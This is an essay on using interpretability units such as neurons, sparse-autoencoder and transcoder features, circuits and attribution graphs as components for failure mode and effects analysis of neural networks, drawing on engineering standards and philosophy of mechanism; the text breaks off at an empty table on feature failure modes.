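# Interpretability features and circuits as components for failure mode and effects analysis of neural networks

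## How FMEA works and why it needs components

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out how a system could fail before it does. They divide the system into components, list the ways each component could fail, and trace what each failure would do to the whole system. They record the results in a worksheet, usually with one row per failure. *Failure Mode Modular De-Composition* (Clark, 2013) traces the method to the mass production of cars in the 1940s, when companies wanted to find their most costly defects first. European law now requires proof of an FMEA for a large share of safety-critical products.

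Companies also put neural networks into products that go through this kind of analysis, such as cars and medical equipment. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted. No engineer decided what any of those numbers is for, so the network lacks the parts list that an FMEA starts from. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have proposed single neurons, learned features and circuits as candidate parts. Whether any of these could serve as FMEA components depends on whether networks really compute with such units, whether researchers find the same units each time they look, whether the units account for all of the network's behaviour, and whether an analyst can trace a failure to a unit and follow the failure's effects.

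### The procedure

The current international standard is *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An older American standard, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), describes the worksheet more fully. The department withdrew the standard in 1998, but engineers still use its vocabulary.

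An analyst first chooses how finely to divide the system. The Department of Defense calls the levels of division indenture levels, such as an aircraft, the radio in the aircraft, a circuit board in the radio, and a resistor on the board. Whatever gets its own rows at the chosen level is an item, or component. In the hardware approach, the analyst lists physical parts and asks how each could fail. This works when the parts can be, in the department's words, "uniquely identified from schematics, drawings, and other engineering and design data". When they can't, or when the system is too complex, the analyst uses the functional approach and lists the outputs that the system has to deliver. This requires much less knowledge of the system's internals, but if nobody can see inside the system, the analysis stops at its outputs.

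Next the analyst writes down each item's function, and then its failure modes. IEC defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs". Its online vocabulary, Electropedia, gives the examples of a valve that does not open, an engine that does not start and, for software, timeout logic that times out too early. These count as failures only because someone has already specified what the valve, engine or timeout should do. To keep analysts from overlooking modes, the Department of Defense has them check every output against a list of typical conditions: the item operates too early, fails to start on time, works intermittently, fails to stop, loses its output or produces degraded output.

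The analyst then uses block diagrams of how the items connect to trace each failure mode, recording its local effect on the item itself, its effect on the next level up, and its end effect on the whole system. At the next level, the analyst treats a module as one item and its failed outputs as its failure modes, so the same step repeats at every level. The analyst assumes that each failure is the only one in the system, but the department makes an exception for failures that nobody would notice. For those, the analyst must also consider what would happen if a second failure occurred in addition to the hidden one.

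The remaining columns give the probable causes, how an operator would detect the failure, any backup or safety device that limits the damage, and a severity category, from I (death or loss of the system) to IV (an unscheduled repair). Many industries rank the rows by a risk priority number. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes this number as the product of three scores, for severity, likelihood and how hard the failure is to detect.

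### One resistor in a millivolt reader

Clark's worked example is a small instrument that measures voltages of a few millivolts. An amplifier enlarges the input, a converter turns the result into a number, and a microprocessor reports it. Two resistors, R1 and R2, set the amplifier's gain to 1 + R2/R1. R1 connects the amplifier's minus input to ground, and R2 connects its output to the minus input. If R1 is 1 kilohm and R2 is 99 kilohms, the gain is 100, and an input of 10 millivolts comes out as 1 volt.

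Clark works through the case where R1 shorts. The rows for an open and a drifted resistor follow from the gain formula.

| Item and function | Failure mode | Local effect | Next level: amplifier output for a 10 mV input | End effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, sets the gain together with R2 | Open | Gain falls from 100 to 1 | 0.01 V | Instrument reports 0.1 mV | None, if readings near zero are normal |
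| R1 | Short | Minus input sits at ground, gain becomes enormous | Stuck at maximum | Reading out of range | Range check in the software |
| R1 | Resistance drifts up by 10% | Gain falls to 91 | 0.91 V | Instrument reports 9.1 mV | None, the reading looks normal |

An analyst can learn from the worksheet, without building anything, that the short is the most violent of these failures and the easiest to catch, while the drift is mild but nothing in the instrument would reveal it. The analyst can't fill in the severity column until somebody decides what the instrument is for, since the same fault can be trivial in one product and fatal in another. Clark gives the example of a leaking O-ring, which causes a drip in a garden hose but the loss of the vehicle and crew in a space shuttle.

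Failure modes come from catalogues. FMD-91, a US military compilation, attributes 52% of failures in fixed film resistors to opening, 31.8% to drift, 3.9% to shorting, and most of the rest to defects in the film, substrate or leads. Clark counts those defects as opens too, which raises the share of opens to about 64%. The European gas-burner standard EN298 leaves out drift. Resistors drift mainly when they are overloaded, and EN298 requires designers to stay 40% below the rated power and voltage. So even for a resistor, the list of failure modes depends partly on how designers are required to use it.

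### Why a parts list supports a claim of completeness

A safety assessor wants to know that the analyst has not missed a hazard. In a hardware FMEA, the drawings list every part in the product, decades of field returns and laboratory tests have shown how each type of part fails, and the schematic shows how the parts affect one another. If all of this is correct, the worksheet must include any hazard that begins with the failure of a single part. The worksheet is also finite. For example, an instrument with 100 parts and three failure modes per part needs 300 rows. Someone who doubts that the worksheet is complete can ask which part or failure mode is missing and get a definite answer.

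The Department of Defense builds the same idea into its arithmetic. It gives each failure mode a criticality number,

C = β × α × λ × t

where λ is the failure rate of the part, t is the operating time, α is the fraction of the part's failures that take this particular form, and β is the probability that the failure mode, once it occurs, leads to the stated harm. If the analyst has listed all the failure modes of a part, the α values for that part sum to one. The percentages for the film resistor sum to 99.8%, which leaves nothing but a rounding error for unknown ways of failing.

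The argument is weaker in practice than in theory. EN298 has no entry for operational amplifiers, the chips central to circuits like the millivolt reader, so analysts following it derive the failure modes by imagining each pin disconnected and each pair of neighbouring pins shorted. Clark gets fourteen scenarios this way for a common dual amplifier. None of them makes the amplifier respond too slowly, because that fault arises inside the chip. The procedure covers every pin but misses the most common failure, which accounts for half of all amplifier failures according to FMD-91.

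Tracing is laborious too. Checking each failure mode of that 100-part instrument against every other part takes 100 × 99 × 3 = 29,700 checks, and Clark's count rises to 2,910,600 for pairs of simultaneous failures. Nobody does this for a real product. Analysts follow the signal's path and use their experience to judge which other parts matter.

The argument covers only failures in which some part does not do what it should. If every part meets its specification but the design is wrong, no row in a hardware worksheet will show the error.

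### Software and machine learning

Software does not wear out, so its failures are design faults that stay hidden until some input exposes them. A resistor can work when it leaves the factory and become an open circuit five years later, but a program that mishandles an input would have mishandled it on the day of release, and so would every other copy. Software's failure rate per hour therefore measures how often users supply such inputs, and no catalogue can list the standard failure modes of a newly written function.

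The Department of Defense excluded software from its standard. The IEC standard covers software, processes and human actions, and one of its examples is a program that calculates blood sugar. Clark proposes treating each software function as a component, using contract programming, in which the programmer states what must be true of a function's inputs and what the function guarantees about its outputs. Violations of these contracts then serve as the failure modes, replacing "open" and "short". This is a reasonable fix for ordinary code, where a programmer divided the work into functions and knows what each one is for, but nobody writes such contracts for the inside of a neural network.

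*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the functional safety standard for road vehicles, asks whether neural networks introduce new kinds of failure. It classes a neuron that randomly changes its connections at runtime as an ordinary fault in the underlying software. Faults in the training data, learning algorithm or network layout are specific to machine learning, but they can only raise the error rate, so they all produce the same failure mode: an incorrect output for some input. The study concludes that the existing FMEA requirements apply unchanged. That is reasonable when the network is a single component of a larger system, but a row that reads "incorrect output" is of little use to someone who needs to know which inputs will go wrong.

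*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) takes a similar approach to the software that a self-driving car uses to perceive its surroundings. The items are modules and their outputs. For example, a camera-based detector can miss an object or misclassify it. The analyst can always add a generic "unknown failure mode" to cover anything else, which makes the list complete by definition, but that row doesn't describe any specific failure.

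Most published FMEAs of machine learning do not analyse the internals of the trained network. Some analyse the process that produces the network or the process in which it is used. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, adapts the process FMEA that car makers use for production lines. Its items are eleven development steps, from requesting data through training and deployment to analysing feedback. At the data collection step, for instance, one failure is that engineers gather too little data, the effect is an inadequate training set, and the remedy is to sample a wide variety of scenes, including rare events. At the next step, cameras and lidar can fall out of sync, and time stamps help to realign them. Schmitt and colleagues say that they treat machine learning as a process "rather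 than a model". *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) also analyses a process, using the steps of a hospital's clinical workflow as its items.

In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) start instead from what the system has to deliver. They use the FMEA handbook of the American and German car industry associations (AIAG and VDA), which lists seven ways a function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. They add an eighth, a function that comes too early, and test the scheme on a cruise control that reads traffic signs. They also find that some of the seven lose their meaning when the output is a category. A classifier that mistakes one sign for another has given a wrong value, which can't be excessive the way a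 speed can. They follow the handbook's rule of thumb that failure modes "are measured in the same unit as the function", so an analyst has to specify the function before listing its failures.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) comes closer to analyzing the model itself. Its example table, for a pedestrian detector, lists classes of error and the insufficiencies in the model that underlie them. These insufficiencies describe the model as a whole and do not locate a fault in any part of it. The most recent scheme, the AI-FMEA in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), sorts failures by whether they originate in data, models, tools, people, attackers or governance. Its entries under "models", such as hallucination and brittleness, also describe the model as a whole.

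Three searches of the preprint literature found no FMEA whose items are learned features or circuits, but the search was small and one may exist.

### What a transformer is made of

Most evidence about the internals of neural networks concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that researchers still often use in experiments, each vector has 768 numbers.

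These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so each token carries a running total through the stack. Researchers call this total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so an early layer can directly affect any later one. The model uses the final total for each token to compute a probability for every possible next token.

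Each layer has two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's stream. The other kind is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time and consists of neurons. If h is the vector that reaches the MLP, then, leaving aside some rescaling, neuron i computes a single number, its activation,

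aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

and adds aᵢvᵢ to the residual stream. Here wᵢ is the pattern of input to which the neuron responds, bᵢ shifts its threshold, σ is a simple curve that flattens negative values to nearly zero, and vᵢ is the direction in which the neuron writes. Training fixes wᵢ, bᵢ and vᵢ, while aᵢ changes with every input. The word "activation" also covers the whole set of such numbers at one place in the network, and that set is again a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

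GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons in each layer, or 144 heads and 36,864 neurons in all. Anyone with the model's files can read every connection exactly, which is a better schematic than most hardware analysts get. An analyst could easily list all the neurons in a worksheet but would have trouble filling in the column for each item's function. Training adjusted the neurons together until the model predicted text well, without anyone assigning a function to any of them.

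## The candidate components: neurons, learned features, circuits and attribution graphs

Interpretability researchers already do something like the first steps of an FMEA. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the usual cycle, in which researchers split a network into pieces, propose a function for each piece, and test the proposal by intervening on the network. If the test fails, they revise the pieces or the functions and start again. An FMEA analyst could take the pieces as items and copy the proposed functions into the worksheet. Researchers have split networks in several ways, though, and the method they use limits what an analyst can do with the resulting pieces.

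### Neurons

Neurons are already in the model's files, so they don't need to be extracted. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector vᵢ to the residual stream, and only the amount varies. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats each neuron as a steering vector, which pushes the model towards certain outputs with a strength that depends on the context.

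A neuron's output is sometimes easier to describe than the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John, so an analyst who relied on it would write the wrong function in the worksheet.

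The formula for aᵢ given earlier fits GPT-2. Many newer models use gated neurons, in which two input patterns set the activation:

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · h) × (uᵢ · h)

SiLU is a curve similar to σ in that formula, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a gated neuron can either add vᵢ to the stream or subtract it, and may need two entries for its function. The "John" neuron works by subtracting. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that gated neurons make good units of analysis, but for several years most researchers looked for other units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give a typical reason: one neuron in their small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspected superposition, the hypothesis that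 a network represents more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. If so, the components to list are these directions, which must first be found.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it like this, where h is an activation vector from any chosen place in the model:

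z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sparsity penalty on z)

The encoder turns h into z, a long list of feature activations that are nearly all zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction, which is one column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. The first term of the loss penalises bad approximations, the second penalises using many features, and α sets the balance between them. Training the SAE does not change the original model.

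In the original design, σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the penalty is the sum of the activations. Two variants are now common. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged.

A small example shows what these choices do. Take an activation with just two numbers, h = (1.3, 1.4), and a dictionary with three directions:

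d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions as its input patterns, with no biases. It multiplies h by each direction and gets 1.3, 1.4 and 1.9. A plain ReLU leaves all three features on, and the decoder returns (2.44, 2.92), which is far too large because the directions overlap and the sum counts the same content twice. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the third feature:

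z = (0, 0, 1.9)

ĥ = 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.14, 1.52)

h − ĥ = (0.16, −0.12)

The leftover vector is the reconstruction error, and its squared length is 0.04. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5 gives the same answer. A ReLU with a bias of −1.5 would also set the first two features to zero, but it would reduce the third from 1.9 to 0.4.

There are other ways to describe the same activation with this dictionary, and the best one depends on α:

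| z | Squared error | Sum of activations | Loss if α = 0.1 | Loss if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 1.4, 0) | 0 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 2.70 |
| (0.25, 0, 1.75) | 0 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| (0, 0, 1.9) | 0.04 | 1.9 | 0.23 | 1.94 |

With the weak penalty, the best of the three descriptions uses two features and has no error. With the strong penalty, the best one uses a single feature and leaves something out. The strong penalty also favours understating that feature's activation. Lowering it from 1.9 to 1.4 raises the squared error to 0.29 but reduces the loss to 1.69. So the number of features active on a given input depends partly on a setting the researcher chose, unlike the number of resistors on a circuit board.

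Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors. They tried dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 features but mainly studied one with 4,096. They also had to reset features that stopped activating during training, to match data that the SAE was reconstructing badly. The main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of GPT-2, with 64 active on each token.

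Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder because more powerful search methods could find features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the network itself cannot compute. An SAE has about the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at picking out features. They wanted a dictionary that accounts for a significant part of what the layer does, in which people can say when each feature is active and the feature's effects on later layers fit that description. An FMEA would need the same properties. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

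### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the network's state at one place, but an FMEA also requires knowing how one part affects another. SAE features make this hard to work out because each one typically combines a great many neurons. To find how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it, an analyst has to trace the effect through all of those neurons and their nonlinearities, and the result holds only for the input analyzed. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an early feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. Analyzing one prompt can establish that this happened, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature or whether Polish surnames always do.

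Their solution, the transcoder, has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. It reads what goes into an MLP layer and learns to predict what comes out:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(h) − m̂‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in z)

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an analyst can follow a transcoder feature forward with simple arithmetic. Let dᵢ be the direction in which feature i writes and eⱼ the input pattern of feature j in a later layer. At the same token, feature i contributes

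zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the input of feature j. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. If dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.3 and feature i has an activation of 2, it contributes 0.6. The number 0.3 plays much the same role as the gain of the amplifier in the millivolt reader, which an analyst can calculate from the two resistors before anyone applies a voltage. Individual neurons have fixed connections of this kind too, since vᵢ · wⱼ does not depend on the prompt either.

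The fixed connections can also help fill in the function column. Without running GPT-2 small on any text, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one feature's input pattern by the vector for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones. In a blind test, they tried to interpret 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, an open research model. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

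If a feature affects a later token through an attention head, its contribution also depends on how strongly the head attends from the later token to the earlier one, and that changes with every prompt.

Ordinary transcoders also produce many near-duplicates, because a model often amplifies the same information in layer after layer and each layer's transcoder learns its own feature for it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, use cross-layer transcoders to avoid this. A feature still reads from one layer, but it can write to that layer and all later ones. The prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ is then a sum over every layer k up to and including ℓ:

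m̂_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) z_k

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in the first layer. The resulting explanation is shorter but no longer follows the model's sequence of steps. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, an interaction missing from the cross-layer version. If this interaction really occurs in the model, a worksheet built on cross-layer features would have no row for it.

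Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train, because each feature needs a separate output direction for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and estimate that training 5 million features for Google's Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) have since released open software for this training in *CLT-Forge*. They trained about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, and compressed the run's stored activations from roughly 20 terabytes to about 4.

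After training, the features are numbered directions without names. To label one, researchers look at the passages that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely, and then they or a language model write a short description. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but they made many mistakes themselves, even in arithmetic. They thought one feature stood for any sum ending in 5, when it stood for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could catch such errors by running all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100. Errors in the labels of safety-relevant features would be harder to find, because nobody can run every possible request for help with something dangerous.

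Ameisen and colleagues also found that the fixed connection weights alone are a poor guide to which features affect which. When millions of features share one residual stream, almost every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together, and some of these unused connections are among the strongest in the model. When the researchers weighted each connection by how often its two features are active together, many more of the top connections made sense. This correction works badly for inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active alongside it, so the result is like an engineering schematic that omits the interlocks.

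### Circuits

A circuit is a part of the network's computation that researchers believe carries out one behaviour. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the word first meant a set of directions in activation space and the weights that connect them. Many researchers now use it more loosely for any subgraph of the model, whether the nodes are whole attention heads, neurons or learned features.

Researchers choose which components belong to a circuit by interfering with the model. In ablation, they switch off a component, or replace its activation with an average, and measure how much worse the model does at the task. Activation patching uses two prompts. Suppose a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" and the same sentence about Tiger Woods with "golf". A researcher runs the Jordan prompt and saves every activation, then runs the Woods prompt but overwrites the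 output of one attention head with its saved value. If the model now leans towards "basketball", that head carries information about which athlete the sentence mentions. The researcher repeats this for every component and keeps those with large effects.

Patching requires a separate run of the model for each component. Conmy and colleagues automated it with a procedure that works recursively through the graph, and later researchers reduced the computation with attribution patching, which uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of every patch. Both methods show which components matter for a task, but as Ameisen and colleagues point out, neither explains what the components do, so an analyst would still have to fill in the function column.

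To check the result, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. They call the score faithfulness. One common version is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m measures performance on the task, for instance how much higher the model scores "basketball" than "golf". If the full model has a margin of 4.0, the model with everything ablated has 0.5, and the circuit alone has 3.3, then faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5, or 80%.

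The faithfulness score depends on how the researcher ablates activations. Setting an activation to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, while replacing it with an average or a value from another prompt disturbs the model differently. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method.

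Circuits can also share parts, unlike modules of an engineered product such as an aircraft's radio and landing gear. One attention head can belong to many circuits, because large components play unrelated roles in different kinds of text. Researchers also find circuits one task at a time; one example is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to work out who received an object. A collection of circuits therefore doesn't divide up the model the way a parts list divides up a product, and an analyst can't tell when the collection is complete, because there is no list of all the tasks.

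Researchers disagree about which units to build circuits from. Ameisen and colleagues found that learned features did substantially better on all their measures than neurons whose weaker activations had been removed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and traces circuits directly through neurons. If that result holds, an analyst could trace circuits without training a dictionary.

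### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a wiring diagram for one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the method with cross-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applied it to Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models with ordinary transcoders. One prompt in the paper starts with an example description of a therapist or some other professional, then continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it.

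To build a graph, researchers first replace every MLP layer with its transcoder, which gives a replacement model made of features. This replacement only roughly matches the original model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement with the largest dictionary predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that were easy for the original.

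They then correct the copy for the prompt they want to study. At each layer, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version of it. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors the model uses to rescale its activations at their values from the original run. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only on this prompt, because the corrections and frozen values came from this prompt.

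The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors that the researchers added back, and the possible next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the total strength of all the direct routes from s to t, including those through the frozen attention heads. Since nothing along these routes is nonlinear any more, a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its input. For example, a feature might receive 1.2 and 0.9 from two other features, −0.4 from a third and 0.3 from an error node, for a total of 2.0. The arithmetic always balances, but nobody can say where the 0.3 came from, because error nodes have no incoming edges and no description.

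A graph like this can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it. They take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to one. If A is the resulting matrix, they can add up the influence along paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes. They keep the nodes that account for 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. They say they picked these thresholds by hand, and the choice strongly affects the size of the graph. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, the default node threshold of 80% leaves 55 nodes, while 95% leaves 236 and 70% leaves 27.

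Finally, researchers group similar nodes by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat the three as a single unit because only the word's first letter, D, matters in that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods worked well enough, so two analysts could end up with different items from the same graph.

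For the prompt about financial records, Hanna and Ameisen found features for accounting that activate features for saying "an". They checked this by setting such features to zero across a set of similar prompts. The model became less likely to give the right article when the answer was "an", but barely changed when the answer was "a", the more common article, which it tends to choose anyway. The effect of the same fault in the same kind of unit can therefore depend on the prompt, which makes it hard to write a single entry in the end effect column.

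Every attribution graph leaves some things out. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The resulting graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Graphs also include only active features. If a model makes something up because a feature for "can't answer" failed to activate, the graph will omit that feature unless the researcher already suspects it and adds it. An attribution graph would therefore miss the kind of failure in which a part doesn't start, which engineers routinely list.

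Items are also hard to carry over from one graph to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They say the field's ideal is a set of interpretable units whose connections are valid for every input, and their graphs fall short because each is valid only locally. An FMEA needs such units too. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards them, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted much of its effort to work that could help with AI safety within about 18 months.

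### The candidates as worksheet items

Neurons and learned features would require very long worksheets. If an analyst checked each of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons against the Department of Defense's six typical failure conditions, the worksheet would have 221,184 rows. The largest dictionary of learned features for Claude 3.5 Haiku would need 180 million rows. Language models could perhaps fill in that many, but an assessor could check only a sample. Attribution graphs are small enough to read, but an analyst would need a new one for every prompt.

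| Candidate | How many | Native or learned | Holds for | Connections between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 36,864 in GPT-2 small | Native | All inputs | Fixed weights at the same token; routes through attention vary with the prompt |
| SAE feature | Researcher's choice, e.g. 512 to 131,072 for one layer of 512 neurons | Learned | All inputs | No fixed weights across an MLP layer; analysts estimate them input by input |
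| Transcoder feature | Researcher's choice, e.g. 163,840 per layer for Qwen-3 | Learned | All inputs | Fixed weights at the same token, many of them unused; routes through attention vary |
| Cross-layer transcoder feature | Researcher's choice, up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Learned | All inputs | As for transcoders, with shorter chains |
| Circuit | One per task, with no complete list of tasks | A selection of native or learned parts | Prompts for one task | Usually measured by patching or ablation |
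| Attribution graph node | Tens to hundreds per prompt after pruning | Learned features, plus tokens and unexplained errors | One prompt | Exact and linear, as long as attention stays frozen |

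## What a failure mode of an internal unit would be

An analyst can give any of these candidates a row in a worksheet, but the row is only useful if the candidate is a working part of the network. A resistor qualifies because it has a boundary, a function and known effects on its neighbours. Animals, brains and economies are harder cases because nobody designed their parts. Philosophers and systems theorists have devised tests for what counts as a working part in such systems, and these tests also suit trained networks.

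### What counts as a component

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak compared with those inside them. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

Simon's example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Suppose four cubicles stand in a row, the first two in one room at 26 and 22 degrees and the other two in the next room at 18 and 14, and heat passes through a partition a hundred times as easily as through the wall. If the temperature difference between cubicles in the same room halves every 20 minutes, the difference between the two rooms takes almost three days to halve. After a few hours, one thermometer per room is enough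 to describe the temperatures throughout the building.

Simon also checks for this structure with a table that has a row and a column for each cubicle and shows how easily heat flows between each pair. If the cubicles are grouped by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal. An analyst could make the same kind of table from the connections between a network's units and treat each block as a component. The blocks may not be clear, since Ameisen and colleagues found that almost every pair of learned features has some connection through the residual stream. But Simon counts an economy as nearly decomposable even though consumer spending has strong links to most industries, and the residual stream might be a similar exception.

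Drawing a boundary around a block doesn't tell us its function. Bechtel and Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity*, describe two steps that biologists use to find functions. Decomposition separates a system into functional and structural components, and localization assigns particular functions to particular structures. They stress that both steps can go wrong. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, adds that the parts don't have to be isolated from each other. Researchers have identified 32 visual areas in the macaque brain, with about a third of all possible connections between them, and still think that different areas handle colour, shape and movement. Bechtel requires only that we can say what each part does, even if other parts modulate it.

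The jobs may not be the ones an outsider would expect. Bechtel compares a computer program for keeping a steam engine at a steady speed with James Watt's governor, whose arms swing outwards as the flywheel speeds up and close the steam valve through a linkage. Each piece of the governor has a job, but these jobs don't match the steps of the program. Similarly, an analyst who decides what steps a language model must go through before looking for a feature for each could be looking for jobs that no feature has.

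In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that some explanations in neuroscience violate both decomposition and localization. Burnston replies in *Getting over Atomism* that this kind of complexity rules out only parts with one fixed function each. A part can have different functions in different contexts, and researchers can still decompose the system within each context. If Burnston is right, a feature that does several jobs can still be a component, but the analyst needs a list of the contexts and separate rows for each.

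The most precise test comes from Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. In Craver's earlier version, called mutual manipulability, something is a working part if changing it changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes it. Critics objected that the second half makes no sense. What the whole does consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change the whole first and then see whether a part follows. The revised test avoids this by intervening on the input instead. Its running example is a worm that backs away when something touches its head. To show that a certain sensory neuron is part of the mechanism, a researcher needs four results:

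1. With the neuron silenced, a touch no longer makes the worm back away normally.
2. Stimulating the neuron makes the worm back away without a touch.
3. When a touch makes the worm back away, the neuron fires.
4. The activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and in an overlapping range.

The fourth condition, which Craver and colleagues call matching, excludes effects that never occur in normal life. For instance, overstimulating the neuron can kill it, but brushing the worm's head with a hair can't.

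A unit that passes all four tests is a working part, but some working parts don't pass them all. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other takes over, so the first test finds no effect. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the pedal spindle in place, but stimulating the bracket can't drive the bicycle. An FMEA worksheet has to list backups like the second kidney, and researchers who look for parts by ablation alone would miss them.

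In an FMEA, a component is a unit that interacts strongly with only a few others and has a function that an analyst can state, at least for a given context. It must also lie on the causal path from input to output, so that changing it within its normal range changes the output.

### Five ways a feature could fail

There is no equivalent of FMD-91 for learned features. The list below is new and comes from asking what can go wrong between a feature's input and its effect. In the table, a is the feature's actual activation on some input, and a* is the activation it would have if it functioned correctly.

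| Failure mode | Definition | Example | Hardware counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
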